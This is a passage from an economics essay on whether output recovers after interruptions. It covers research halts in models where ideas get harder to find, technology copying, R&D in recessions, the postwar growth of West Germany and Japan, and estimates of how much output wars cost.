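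If φ is 1, a loss of skills is permanent. If φ is 0.9, a 10% loss shrinks to 3.6% after ten years. Such lasting damage, or hysteresis, greatly affects policy advice. In the paper's main example, a dollar of government spending raises output by $4.50 over time with hysteresis, compared with $0.80 without it. But in real data, a φ slightly below 1 would be as hard to distinguish from 1 as a slow return to trend is from a unit root.

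### When discoveries get harder

Jones proposed a more general version in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = θ*LA*^φ, with φ below 1

Here φ describes how existing knowledge affects new research. If φ is positive, old discoveries make new ones easier. If φ is negative, researchers have already made the easiest discoveries, so each new one takes more work. Romer's model is the borderline case in which φ equals 1.

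Multiplying both sides by (1−φ)*A*^(−φ) gives

d(*A*^(1−φ))/d*t* = (1−φ)θ*L*

The right-hand side contains research effort but not knowledge, so a year of research adds the same amount to *A*^(1−φ) whenever it takes place. Knowledge therefore depends only on the total amount of research done so far.

Suppose 1−φ is 3 and research effort has long grown by 4% a year. Cumulative research then also grows by 4% a year, and knowledge, which varies with its cube root, grows by 1.33%. Now suppose all research stops for five years and then resumes at the level it would have reached without the stoppage.

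| Years after research resumes | Missed research, as a share of the total without the halt | Knowledge below its old path | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 6.4% | 5.0 years |
| 10 | 12% | 4.2% | 3.2 years |
| 20 | 8% | 2.8% | 2.1 years |
| 50 | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0.6 years |

The initial loss is the same as in Romer's model, but it fades over time. Nobody ever does the missed research, but it becomes a smaller and smaller share of the total. Growth is also faster than usual after the restart, at 1.6% a year instead of 1.33%, because researchers still have the easier discoveries left to make.

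This recovery happens only if research effort returns immediately to its old path. After a five-year halt, the country would need 22% more researchers than it had when research stopped, so universities would have to keep training them during the halt. If effort instead restarts at its old level and grows by 4% a year, all later progress comes five years late, and knowledge stays permanently 6.4% below its old path. This loss is as large as in Romer's model, but its cause is the shortage of researchers. For a halt in AI development, it would similarly matter whether the supply of researchers and computing hardware kept growing.

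Recovery is also weaker if research effort was not growing before the halt. The halt then removes five years' worth of research, and if effort stays constant, the delay remains five years. The percentage gap still shrinks, but only because growth slows on both paths.

### How much harder do discoveries get?

If research effort and knowledge both grow steadily, dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an estimate of 1−φ. For example, if research effort grows 4% a year and knowledge grows 1.33% a year as a result, the estimate is about 3.

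The best-known estimates come from Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that research effort in the United States had increased more than twentyfold since the 1930s while productivity growth had not risen, so growth per unit of research effort had fallen by about 5% a year. They estimated 1−φ for the whole economy at about 3, which makes φ about −2.

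Their estimates vary widely between technologies. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but transistor numbers were growing by about 35% a year, so research got only slightly harder with each percentage point of progress. They put 1−φ at about 0.2 for chips.

When 1−φ is low, an interruption looks much worse as a percentage gap than as a delay. Suppose a technology improves by 35% a year with research effort that grows by 7%. Twenty years after a five-year halt, it is only about one year behind its old path but 31% below it. If research effort has returned to its old path, the delay depends only on how fast that effort grows, while φ determines how large a percentage gap the delay represents.

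Defenders of Romer's approach reply that research on each product could be as productive as ever, even though total research across the economy rises without raising growth. As an economy grows, it makes more kinds of product, and researchers may be spread across more of them. If so, a missed year of research might still do permanent damage. Bloom and his co-authors tested this by studying individual technologies, including chips, crops and medicines, and found falling research productivity there too. That weakens the objection, although their cases are not a random sample of all technologies.

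Later work suggests that 3 may be too high a value for 1−φ. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (2024) that the average ability of researchers fell as the profession expanded. If so, effective research effort grew more slowly than the number of researchers, and the same data imply a lower value. The value would also be lower if teams often make the same discovery, because doubling the number of researchers would then less than double the number of discoveries.

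The next table repeats the five-year halt with lower values. In every row, knowledge normally grows by 1.33% a year and is 6.4% below its path when research resumes.

| 1−φ | Growth of effective research effort | Gap after 20 years | Gap after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% a year | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 2.7% a year | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 1.3% a year | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| 0 (Romer's model) | none | 6.4% | 6.4% |

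On these estimates, missed research probably does not lower output permanently, but the loss could easily outlast a career. With a value of 1, half of the loss remains after 50 years. All the estimates come from periods in which research kept growing, so they provide no direct evidence about how well a field restarts after a complete stop.

### Copying from the frontier

Most countries get most of their technology from abroad, and a country that copies can recover more easily than one that has to invent. Nelson and Phelps proposed in 1966 that a follower's technology *A* grows faster the further it is behind the technology frontier *T*:

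growth rate of *A* = *c* × (*T* − *A*)/*A*

The value of *c* depends on how well the population can understand and use new methods, which Nelson and Phelps linked to education. If *c* is 8% and the frontier advances by 2% a year, the follower settles at 80% of the frontier. The frontier is then 25% above the follower's level, and 8% of 25% is 2%, so the follower also grows by 2% a year.

If the follower adopts nothing new for five years while the frontier moves on, its technology falls to 72% of the frontier level and is 9.5% below its old path. When adoption resumes, its technology grows by about 3% a year, because the follower has more foreign inventions to copy. The gap to its old path shrinks to 3.5% after ten years and 1.3% after twenty. A country already at the frontier can't recover this way, because there is nobody ahead of it to copy.

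If the interruption also damages education in the follower country and lowers *c* to 6%, the country settles at 75% of the frontier instead of 80%. Its growth rate returns to 2%, but its technology stays 6% below its earlier trend. The model can therefore produce either a return to trend or a permanent level loss, depending on whether the shock only delays copying or also reduces the country's ability to copy.

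### Do firms do less research in recessions?

A recession slows research instead of stopping it, so the damage depends on how far research falls. Cerra and colleagues cite indirect evidence from Fatás (2000), who found that movements in output last longer in countries with faster long-run growth. We would expect this if recessions interrupt the source of growth, since a fast-growing country loses more from each year without progress. But fast-growing countries are often catching up with richer ones, and when their growth slows as they close the gap, the slowdown can look like lasting damage from an earlier recession.

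Comin and Gertler (2003), in *Medium Term Business Cycles*, compared output with a much smoother trend than the usual filters produce, to capture swings that last about a decade. Measured this way, American output per person typically deviated from its trend by 4.1% between 1948 and 2001, compared with 2.4% on the usual measure. They also measured research more directly, using spending on research and development (R&D). Both R&D spending and total factor productivity rose and fell with these longer cycles.

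In Comin and Gertler's model, weak demand makes new inventions less profitable, so firms develop and adopt fewer of them. The model reproduces most of the cyclical movement in productivity without any initial shock to technology. This makes it plausible that slumps slow innovation, but the data would also fit if firms cut research because they had run out of promising ideas.

Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues (2019), in *Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence*, separated the invention of technologies from their adoption. They traced the spread of 26 technologies, from tunnel kilns to CT scanners, through British and American industry between 1947 and 2003. When output was 1% below trend, the ratio of firms that used a technology to firms that didn't grew about 3.7 percentage points a year more slowly. In Britain, three internet-related technologies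 spread about 75% more slowly during the slump of 2008 and 2009.

American total factor productivity fell by about 8% relative to trend between 2005 and 2015, and a model by Anzoategui and his co-authors attributes about 6 percentage points of this to slower invention and adoption of technology. In the model, the decline before 2008 came mainly from less productive research, while most of the later decline came from slow adoption caused by the financial crisis. This timing partly supports Fernald and colleagues, who think productivity growth slowed before the crisis. The split between research and adoption is uncertain because nobody measures adoption across the whole economy, so it had to be inferred from the model.

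If Anzoategui and colleagues are right, much of the loss was recoverable. Suppose firms normally adopt 10 of every 100 available inventions each year, and a slump reduces this to 5. Firms can still adopt the other 5 later. In the estimated model, the stock of unused technologies reached its highest level after the financial crisis, which would have allowed faster growth once adoption picked up. They also say that not every recession has this effect. Output rebounded quickly after the recession of 1981–82, with no visible damage to productivity, which they credit largely to strong monetary and fiscal policy.

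Lower research spending alone could not have produced losses as large as those that follow financial crises. Suppose research normally raises productivity by 2% a year, and research spending falls by 10% for three years. Productivity growth drops to 1.8%, and even in Romer's model the permanent loss is only 0.6%. Research spending can fall much further. Cerra and colleagues cite Albert Queralto's finding that R&D falls by 35% and productivity by 8.5% after banking crises. But a 35% cut would lower growth by 0.7 percentage points a year, so it would take almost 13 years to reduce productivity by 8.5%.

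Another study in their survey, by Cerra, Hakamada and Lama, found that long-run productivity losses after financial crises are more closely related to lost investment than to lost R&D. Firms often acquire new technology by buying new machines, so they also stop modernising when they stop investing.

Recent evidence suggests that research is usually fairly stable. According to Eberly and Crouzet's *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles* (2026), R&D investment rises and falls only a little with output, whereas investment in equipment and buildings swings widely. They think uncertainty may explain the difference. A firm unsure about the future has reason to postpone building a factory, which it can't easily undo, but also has reason to do research that will reduce the uncertainty. They found that this effect was clearest during the COVID-19 pandemic.

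*On the Cyclicality of Research and Development* (Barlevy, 2007) points out that even firms with no apparent difficulty borrowing do less research in a recession, so lack of credit can't be the only reason for the cuts. Barlevy argues that firms are short-sighted about research because others soon benefit from their discoveries.

Suppose a research project costs a firm $4 million in a slump and $5 million in a boom, when workers are busier. Before competitors copy the idea, the firm earns $7 million from it in a slump or $10 million in a boom. Its profit is therefore $3 million in the slump and $5 million in the boom, so it does better by waiting for the boom. But if the invention is eventually worth $100 million to society in either case, society does better if the firm does the research in the slump, when it costs $1 million less. Barlevy concludes that research is probably too concentrated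 in booms, which makes the effects of recessions last longer than they need to.

### Can recessions make an economy more productive?

Some economists have argued that recessions help long-run growth, an idea often associated with Joseph Schumpeter. In one version, firms do more research in a slump because they lose less by moving workers out of production. Most R&D data contradict this, although Eberly and Crouzet's results for the pandemic offer some support.

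In another version, recessions drive the least productive firms out of business and free their workers to move to more productive ones. Suppose 90 workers each produce 100 units and 10 workers at weak firms each produce 60, for a total of 9,600. If the weak firms close and their workers move to the better firms, output rises by about 4% to 10,000, but if those workers stay unemployed, it falls by about 6% to 9,000. Output per employed worker rises from 96 to 100 in both cases, so productivity can rise after a recession even if the country is worse off.

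This argument also assumes that recessions close the least productive firms. In a credit crunch, firms with too much debt are the most likely to fail, and some of them are highly productive. Cerra and colleagues also cite evidence that recessions reduce the number of new businesses that bring new technology to market. If fewer productive firms enter, productivity can fall even as weak firms leave.

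Firms may also delay innovations until after the slump. *Intrinsic Business Cycles* (2013) describes a model in which firms hold back improvements while demand is weak because they will earn more from them once demand recovers. Many firms then release their improvements at about the same time, causing the boom they were waiting for. The economy can then catch up quickly because the recession delayed the use of new ideas but didn't prevent their discovery.

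Recessions could raise productivity in some circumstances by closing weak firms, but this seems unlikely to be the usual result of a severe crisis. The benefit depends on how soon those firms' workers find better jobs, and employment usually stays low for years after a banking crisis.

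## Why did West Germany and Japan grow so fast after 1945?

Between 1950 and 1973, GDP per head tripled in Germany and rose sixfold in Japan, while in the United States it rose by about three-quarters. Economists disagree about how much of the growth in Germany and Japan was recovery from the war and how much came from copying American technology that they had never used before. The figures suggest that recovery mattered more in Germany and copying more in Japan.

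### Income before and after the war

The British economist Angus Maddison estimated GDP per head for most countries in 1990 dollars, adjusted for differences in prices.

| Country | 1913 | 1938 | Postwar low | 1950 | 1960 | 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3,648 | 4,994 | 2,217 (1946) | 3,881 | 7,705 | 11,966 |
| Japan | 1,387 | 2,449 | 1,346 (1945) | 1,921 | 3,986 | 11,434 |
| United States | 5,301 | 6,126 | 8,886 (1947) | 9,561 | 11,328 | 16,689 |

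Maddison's German figures include East Germany, which was poorer, so they understate the West German recovery. West German GDP per head was 73% of the American level in 1960 according to Public Purpose's *14 Nations*, compared with 68% for the whole of Germany in Maddison's data.

The next table compares each country with two counterfactual paths. One extends the country's 1870–1913 growth rate, and the other extends its 1913–1938 rate. The second path is not useful for the United States, because 1938 was a year of deep depression there.

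| Country and trend | 1938 | Postwar low | 1950 | 1960 | 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1870–1913 | −8% | −64% | −41% | 0% | +26% |
| Germany, 1913–1938 | 0% | −60% | −33% | +17% | +54% |
| Japan, 1870–1913 | +22% | −39% | −20% | +44% | +241% |
| Japan, 1913–1938 | 0% | −53% | −40% | −1% | +111% |
| United States, 1870–1913 | −26% | −9% | −7% | −8% | +7% |

Germany regained its pre-1914 path around 1960. Its growth then fell from 7.1% a year in the 1950s to 3.4% between 1960 and 1973, much as we would expect after a return to trend. But 3.4% was twice the pre-1914 rate, and by 1973 Germany was well above its old path.

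Japan's growth rose from 7.6% a year in the 1950s to 8.4% between 1960 and 1973, and didn't slow when income returned to its prewar trend. The date of that return depends on which prewar trend is used, because Japan had already begun to grow faster after 1913. On either trend, however, income in 1973 was more than twice the projected level, so something other than recovery must explain the difference.

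### Four explanations

The best-known account of the postwar boom as a recovery is *The End of the Economic Miracle*, by the Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy, first published in German in 1966. Jánossy argued that the number and skills of a country's workers determine how much it can produce in the long run. In the short run, output also depends on whether those workers have enough workplaces, and above all enough machines. A war can destroy machines while most of the skills survive. Each new machine then adds a lot to output, because a trained worker is ready to use it. Firms earn high returns and invest heavily, and the economy grows fast until its workplaces match its workers' skills again. After that, it can grow only as fast as those skills improve, however much firms invest.

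The German historian Werner Abelshauser argued that Germany had far more to make up than the damage of one war, because two world wars and two severe slumps had kept it below its pre-1914 growth path. In his view, the country had used up this potential for catch-up growth by the early 1960s, so growth would have slowed even without mistakes in economic policy.

Other economists put more weight on the technology gap. *Transition Dynamics in Vintage Capital Models* (Gilchrist and Williams, 2004) cites estimates that total factor productivity in German manufacturing rose from half the American level in 1950 to 80% by 1980, and in Japanese manufacturing from a third in 1955 to 60% by 1980. Both countries had been cut off from foreign technology during the war and the military build-up before it. Kazushi Ohkawa and Henry Rosovsky argued that this long interruption of normal investment left Japan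 with an unusually large pool of modern methods to adopt. If they are right, growth should slow as a country approaches the frontier, whether or not it has regained its own earlier path.

Another explanation is based on institutions, trade and aid. Barry Eichengreen argued that European unions accepted moderate wages after the war in return for a promise that firms would invest their profits. New institutions helped each side trust the other to keep the bargain, and freer trade gave firms larger markets to invest for. Mancur Olson thought defeat had helped Germany and Japan by removing cartels and lobby groups that would have obstructed change. Aid seems less important. Britain received more money than West Germany under the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe that began in 1948, yet grew much more slowly. Japan was not part of the plan.

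Charles Kindleberger and Peter Temin emphasised the supply of labour. In *The Golden Age of European Growth Reconsidered* (2002), Temin argues that the two world wars and the Depression had delayed the move from farming to industry, so Europe had too many farm workers in 1945. Countries grew quickly while those people moved to more productive jobs, and more slowly once most of them had moved.

Suppose half of all workers are on farms, roughly the Japanese share in 1950, and each produces half as much as a worker elsewhere. If the share on farms falls to 15%, output per worker rises by 23%, far less than the almost 500% rise in Japanese GDP per head. Workers in the new jobs must also have become much more productive, and for that Japan needed better machines and methods.

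### Was Germany short of machines?

Jánossy's argument depends on a shortage of capital, but it is doubtful that West German industry had one. Rolf Krengel of the German Institute for Economic Research estimated that industrial machinery in the area that became West Germany was worth 37 billion marks just before the war, 48 billion in 1943 and 42 billion in 1950, at constant prices. Wartime investment had added more machinery than Allied bombing and later removals took away combined. Yet industrial output per worker was about a fifth lower in 1950 than in 1939.

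One reason was that many West German workers were in the wrong places. Bombing had wrecked housing in the industrial cities but done much less damage to machinery. Millions of refugees and Germans expelled from eastern Europe therefore settled in the countryside, where there was housing but little work. At the end of 1950, unemployment was about 22% in rural Schleswig-Holstein and below 5% in industrial North Rhine-Westphalia. City firms struggled to find skilled workers, and in 1949 West German industry used only about two-thirds of its capacity.

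This supports Jánossy's general idea that war had separated workers from the machines they needed, but housing may have been a tighter constraint than machinery. That would help explain the speed of the early recovery, because housing workers near an idle factory is quicker than building a new factory.

Capital was scarcer in the economy as a whole. Gilchrist and Williams think it reasonable to assume that both countries lost 20 to 25% of their capital stock through destruction and dismantling. About 10 million people moved into West Germany between 1945 and 1953, and about 8 million returned to Japan, so each country also had to equip a larger workforce. After allowing for early postwar investment, Gilchrist and Williams put the remaining capital shortfall at around 20% in the early 1950s.

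### Comparing countries

In 1950, Germany and Japan were far below their own earlier paths and far behind the United States, so their records alone don't show how much of their later growth came from recovery and how much from copying. Other countries had only one of these gaps, or neither. The next table uses Maddison's data and the 1870 to 1913 trend.

| Country | Income in 1950 compared with its old trend | Income in 1950 as a share of the American level | Growth a year, 1950–1973 |
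|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 20% below | 20% | 8.1% |
| Portugal | 35% above | 22% | 5.4% |
| Germany | 41% below | 41% | 5.0% |
| Sweden | 27% above | 70% | 3.1% |
| Britain | 3% below | 73% | 2.4% |

Portugal was neutral in the war and had no lost ground to recover, but it still grew slightly faster than Germany. The obvious explanation is that Portugal started further from the frontier. Yet Germany grew almost as fast despite starting with nearly twice Portugal's income, which suggests that recovery also raised its growth. A comparison of five hand-picked countries isn't enough to tell how much each factor mattered.

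Dumke (1990), in *Reassessing the Wirtschaftswunder* ("economic miracle"), tested the two explanations against each other in 16 rich countries between 1950 and 1980. He found that reconstruction and the technology gap both contributed substantially to growth.

Smolny (2000), in *Post‐War Growth, Productivity Convergence and Reconstruction*, also combines the two. Germany, Japan and several other countries grew so fast in the 1950s that they often look like exceptions in studies of how poorer countries catch up with richer ones. Smolny argues that they were catching up to where they had been before the war, and that investment and the spread of knowledge are enough to explain this without any country-specific factor. If so, special German or Japanese institutions are less necessary to explain the growth, but changes that many countries shared, such as freer trade, could still have contributed.

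*Post-war reconstruction and the Golden Age of economic growth* (Vonyó, 2008) gives reconstruction a larger role. Earlier researchers had mostly compared countries over a single period. Vonyó also used changes within each country over time, which gives more reliable estimates. He concluded that reconstruction explains most of the fast growth of the main industrial countries in the 1950s and 1960s and most of the differences in growth between them, and that the boom ended when reconstruction was complete. Labour force growth also contributed substantially. In the poorer OECD countries, rapid growth from the late 1950s came mainly from modernising the structure of the economy.

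That timing is hard to reconcile with the German income figures. If Germany had regained its old path by 1960, recovery cannot explain why it kept growing at twice its old rate. Jánossy's supporters can answer that skills, not past output, determine the true path, and that German skills may have improved faster than output between 1913 and 1950. Vonyó finds that education and skills strongly influence a country's long-run growth potential, but Gilchrist and Williams cite several studies in which rising skills contributed little to the productivity catch-up of either country. The argument also risks being circular, because nobody can observe the path that skills make possible. A researcher who assumes that an economy reached that path when its growth slowed will always find that reconstruction caused the boom.

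### Why a loss of capital is not enough

Germany lost too little capital in the war for Solow's growth model to explain how far its output fell. This is the first problem with using postwar Germany as an example of rebuilding in that model, as textbooks often do. If capital has a one-third share of income, a country would have to lose about 80% of its capital for output to fall 41% below its path, as Germany's did. Germany's capital shortfall was about 20%, which lowers output by only 7% in the Solow model that Gilchrist and Williams use.

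Other features of the two recoveries fit no better.

| | Solow's model after a loss of capital | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business investment as a share of GDP | Jumps, then falls | 14% in the 1950s, 17% in the 1960s | 19% in the 1950s, 26% in the 1960s |
| Capital relative to output | Drops at once, then rises | Fell 2.1% a year in the 1950s, then rose | Fell 4.0% a year in the 1950s, then rose |
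| Employment | Stays close to normal | About 20% below trend in 1950 | About 20% below trend in 1950 |
| Growth of total factor productivity, 1950–1960 | No faster than usual | 4.8% a year | 4.9% a year |

Total factor productivity grew quickly in West Germany and Japan, where output rose much faster than capital and labour could explain. In the United States it grew by only 1.6% a year in the same decade. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that the two countries were merely replacing lost machines, which would have raised output by adding capital.

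Returns on investment also count against the simple model. Robert King and Sergio Rebelo calculated that if a shortage of capital had caused most of the growth, capital would at first have returned about 500% a year. But shareholders earned an average of 25% a year in Germany and 28% in Japan during the 1950s, compared with 16% in the United States.

### Growth through new machines

Gilchrist and Williams explain these patterns with a model in which new technology arrives only in new machines. In 1950, the owner of a loom built in 1935 may know about better methods but has to buy a new loom to use them. They call the difference between German or Japanese equipment and the best available a "machine gap".

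Economists call the model "putty-clay". Before firms build a machine, they can choose how much capital to put into it, as if shaping putty. Afterwards the design is fixed, like fired clay, and each machine needs one worker. A machine of a given quality produces

output = quality × (capital in the machine)^0.36

The owner runs the machine only if its output is worth more than the cost of the worker. If a worker costs 60 and an old machine's output is worth 55, the machine stands idle. As better machines raise wages, more old machines become unprofitable and firms scrap them.

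Suppose a firm has $1,000 to invest. It can buy ten simple machines at $100 each or five elaborate ones at $200 each. By the formula, an elaborate machine produces 28% more than a simple one. If each simple machine produces 1 unit, the ten simple machines produce 10 units and employ ten people, while the five elaborate ones produce 6.4 units and employ five. When many people need jobs, the simple machines are the better choice. Once workers become scarce, firms can expand only by giving each worker more capital.

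In the model, a country short of machines therefore goes through two phases. At first it installs many cheap modern machines and hires the unemployed, so output grows faster than capital. Later it invests more per worker, and capital grows faster than output. This matches both countries, where capital fell and later rose relative to output. It also fits the fall in German unemployment from more than 10% in 1950 to less than 2% by 1960.

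Gilchrist and Williams changed one thing at a time to find out which shock would produce the postwar pattern:

1. They destroyed 20% of the capital stock. Because existing machines can't take on extra workers, employment fell by 15% and output by 17%. This explains the unemployment, but not the rapid growth of productivity.
2. They introduced better technology that worked equally well with old and new machines. Productivity jumped immediately and then hardly grew, unlike productivity in Germany or Japan.
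3. They introduced better technology that worked only in new machines. Productivity now rose gradually as firms replaced their equipment, and capital fell relative to output before rising, as it did in both countries.
4. They combined the loss of capital with new technology that became available in stages, a quarter of it within a year and about three-quarters within five. This version fits best.

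The delay in the last experiment explains why investment began so low, since a firm that expects much better machines in a year or two has a reason to wait. In the model, investment starts about 6 percentage points of GDP below its 1980 level. The actual shortfall was about 3.5 points in Germany in 1950 and 8 points in Japan in 1953. The model's return on capital averages 12% in the early 1950s and 22% in the late 1950s, which is somewhat below what shareholders earned but far more realistic than 500%.

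The model is better evidence of how the catch-up worked than of how much of it came from copying. Gilchrist and Williams chose the size of the technology improvement to match Germany's gain on the United States by 1980, so technology was almost certain to account for much of the growth in the model. The model also fits Japan less well after 1960, when the investment share kept rising instead of levelling off.

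Other economists think the two countries lacked ideas more than machines. Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott, for example, attribute the pattern to the gradual spread of technical and organisational knowledge. The best-fitting version of the putty-clay model partly reflects this view, since firms in it need several years to gain access to the best technology.

Some of the productivity growth in the 1950s came from bringing idle machines back into use, a simpler cause than either account suggests. Restarting machines raises a factory's measured total factor productivity even though its technology hasn't changed. West German industry was still using less than 80% of its capacity in 1950, so part of the 4.8% a year was a return to normal capacity use.

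### The bombed cities of Japan

People sometimes cite the recovery of Japan's bombed cities as evidence that economies return to their old paths. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Donald Davis and David Weinstein studied the populations of 114 Japanese cities before and after the war, some devastated by American bombing and others spared. The worst-hit cities grew faster than the rest after the war, and most returned to their earlier place among Japanese cities within about 15 years. Hiroshima and Nagasaki also recovered. This suggests that a city's size doesn't depend mainly on the businesses and people that happen to be there already, because the worst-hit cities would then have stayed relatively small.

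This is strong evidence that heavy destruction doesn't necessarily change where people live. Harbours, river plains and transport routes remain after a bombing, as do many former residents' claims to land. But the study measured the size of cities relative to one another, so it can't show whether the country as a whole returned to its earlier trend.

Suppose one city has 600,000 people and another 400,000, and bombing reduces the first to 300,000. Some years later they have 480,000 and 320,000. The first city again has 60% of the total, but both cities are 20% smaller than before the bombing. Their shares would also have recovered if both cities had grown to double their pre-bombing size. The study also measured population rather than income, and a city's population can recover long before its residents' incomes do.

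### How much was recovery, and how much was copying?

Growth between 1950 and 1973 had three parts: the growth each country would have had at its old rate, the extra growth that brought it back to its old path, and growth beyond that path. The table shows each part's share, measured in logarithms so that the parts sum to the total, apart from rounding.

| Country and trend | Growth at the old rate | Regaining the old path | Going beyond it |
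|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1870–1913 | 33% | 47% | 21% |
| Germany, 1913–1938 | 26% | 36% | 39% |
| Japan, 1870–1913 | 19% | 12% | 69% |
| Japan, 1913–1938 | 29% | 29% | 42% |

The pre-1914 trend seems the better benchmark for Germany, because using the later one would mean treating the First World War, the hyperinflation of 1923 and the Depression as normal. For Japan, the later trend is more reasonable, since growth there had already accelerated before the Second World War. With these benchmarks, returning to trend accounted for nearly half of Germany's growth, and rising above it for about a fifth. In Japan, the shares were less than a third and about two-fifths.

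Copying contributed more than the last column implies, because both countries also used it to return to their prewar trends. German firms replaced worn-out prewar machines with newer designs. The war had also left both countries further behind the United States. Gilchrist and Williams report that German output per worker fell from 46% of the American level in 1938 to 30% in 1950, that Japan's relative position worsened by about the same proportion, and that neither country regained its prewar position until around 1960. To do so, they had to repair the damage and also adopt what American firms had developed in the meantime.

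The end of the boom also looks like the end of a catch-up. Between 1973 and 1989 German GDP per head grew by 2.0% a year, the same rate as in the United States, and it was 72% of the American level in both years. Japan's growth slowed to 2.9% a year, and its GDP per head had reached 78% of the American level by 1989. Neither country overtook the United States, where income was within 10% of its pre-1914 trend in 1950, 1960 and 1973. Germany and Japan could make up their lost years quickly in part because American firms had kept inventing during that time.

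## Do economies usually recover from war?

West Germany and Japan had regained their prewar paths by about 1960 and then rose far above them. The political scientists A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler argued in 1977 that such comebacks are normal for major powers, and that a defeated country returns within about a generation to the path it would have followed without the war. They called this the "phoenix factor". Studies of many more wars suggest that most recoveries are slower and often incomplete, and that a country's chances of recovering depend heavily on whether peace lasts.

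### The cost of an average war

*The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the output lost in each year after a war begins, using data on 60 economies from 1870 to 2023. In a war of average intensity, output in the country where the fighting takes place falls to almost 10% below its earlier trend by about the fourth year. It is still about 5% below trend after eight years and returns to trend after about twelve. The average war lasts three years, so most of those twelve years are peacetime. Countries that fight only on foreign soil lose no output on average, probably because military spending makes up for lost trade.

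This recovery is full but slow. An economy has to grow about 1.4 percentage points a year faster than usual to get from 10% below trend to 5% below in four years. By comparison, German income per head grew more than 5 points a year faster in the 1950s than it had before 1914. If output moves in straight lines between the figures above, the economy loses roughly seven months of output in total over the twelve years.

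The 10% loss is for a war much bloodier than most. Federle and colleagues measure a war's intensity by adding up the dead, wounded, missing and captured on all sides and dividing by the prewar population of the country where they fought. The 10% loss corresponds to an intensity of 2%, which is close to the average, but a few extremely bloody wars pull the average up, and the median is only 0.15%. In their model the loss is proportional to intensity, so the median war would lower output by less than 1%, and a war twice as bloody as the average would lower it by almost 20%. This helps explain why earlier drafts gave much larger losses. One draft, which covered only wars with more than 10,000 casualties, put the fall at more than 30%.

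Lost machines and buildings explain little of the drop in output. The capital stock falls by just over 4% within eight years. If capital has a one-third share of income, that lowers output by about 1.4%, or roughly a quarter of the shortfall at that point. Total factor productivity, by contrast, drops sharply as soon as the war starts. Lost capital explained little of postwar Germany's fall in output either. But the capital and productivity estimates are less reliable than those for output, because they cover only 40 outbreaks of war rather than 206.

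Federle and colleagues got similar results when they allowed for different trends before and after the world wars, and when they left the world wars out altogether. These checks address a possible objection to the trends they used, which reflect each country's growth over the whole period, including the postwar boom in Germany and Japan.

### Why do other studies find no recovery?

Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *The Economic Consequences of War*, found no sign of recovery in 135 conflicts over the past 75 years. Output was 3.3% lower than in comparable countries when a conflict began and 16% lower ten years later. The average loss over the decade was 12%. (The edition issued by the National Bureau of Economic Research, also by Benmelech and Monteiro, gives 13%, a difference too small to matter here.)

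Chapter 3 of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* for April 2026 (Balima, Ladreit and colleagues, 2026) estimates an output loss of about 3% at the start of a conflict and 7% within five years. A follow-up paper, *Macroeconomics of War and Recovery* (Balima, Ladreit and colleagues, 2026), estimates a loss of about 11% after ten years.

| | Federle and colleagues | Benmelech and Monteiro | Balima and colleagues |
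|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1870–2023 | Past 75 years | 1946–2024 |
| Smallest conflict included | 1,000 battle deaths | 25 battle deaths a year | 25 battle deaths a year, if likely to affect the whole economy |
| Whose output | Countries where the fighting took place | All countries that took part | Countries where the fighting took place |
| Loss after 4–5 years | Almost 10% | Growing | 7% |
| Loss after 10 years | Shrinking | 16% | 11% |
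| Back on trend | After about 12 years | Not within 10 years | Not within 10 years |

All three studies count years from the start of the war. In Benmelech and Monteiro's sample, the median conflict lasts three years, but the average is about ten because a few last for decades, so some countries are still at war in year ten. The finding of no recovery after a decade is good evidence that wars damage economies, but it doesn't show that countries fail to recover in peacetime.

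The choice of comparison countries may also exaggerate the loss. Benmelech and Monteiro compare each country at war with countries that stayed free of conflict from five years before the war began to ten years after. Countries that stay peaceful for so long may be better governed, and might have grown faster anyway. Balima and colleagues think this kind of problem could explain why their own estimates of the loss are smaller. Benmelech and Monteiro report that the two groups followed similar trends before the conflicts, which is reassuring but can't rule out that the peaceful countries would have grown faster later.

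Emi Nakamura, Jón Steinsson, Robert Barro and José Ursúa estimated in 2013 that countries eventually reverse about half of the fall in consumption caused by disasters such as the world wars and the Depression. They used more than a century of consumption data from 24 countries. Consumption should rebound more easily than output after a war, because governments stop taking so many resources for the army. A rebound of only half is therefore a sign of lasting damage.

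### Are civil wars worse?

Most conflicts since 1945 have been civil wars, and these seem to do more lasting harm than wars between states. Benmelech and Monteiro find a loss of 18% ten years after the start of a civil war, compared with 10% for a war between states. Chupilkin and Kóczán's *The economic consequences of war*, which covers almost 400 wars over two centuries, also found that civil wars do more lasting harm. Using synthetic control, it estimated that in the year after a war on a country's own territory, GDP per head was more than 7 percentage points below where it would have been without the war.

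Cerra and Saxena found in 2008 that output partly rebounds after civil wars, unlike after banking crises. According to Balima and colleagues, Hannes Mueller argued in 2012 that correcting measurement problems in Cerra and Saxena's work shows civil wars to be substantially more damaging. When Balima and colleagues applied the same method to conflicts and banking crises, they found that conflicts reduced output more, which supports Mueller.

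It is harder to show that civil wars cause these losses. Federle and colleagues found that growth had usually begun to slow, and inflation to rise, before a civil or colonial war broke out, so some of the later shortfall might have occurred anyway. They found no such warning signs before wars between states. When they studied only those wars, excluding six that governments may have started because of short-term economic trouble, the losses hardly changed. In wars between states, at least, the fighting itself probably caused most of the damage.

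### What happens when the fighting stops

In about 40% of the cases that Balima and colleagues studied, fighting resumed within five years of a conflict ending, and output did not recover. Where peace lasted at least five years, output rose by about 3.9% relative to countries that had not been at war, which is roughly half the typical loss.

If recovery continued at that pace, a country would need nine or ten years of peace to make up a 7% loss. The average war lasts three years, which brings the total close to the twelve years that Federle and colleagues found, so the two sets of results may conflict less than they seem. This calculation is rough, because the 3.9% is an imprecise average and nobody has shown that the pace continues.

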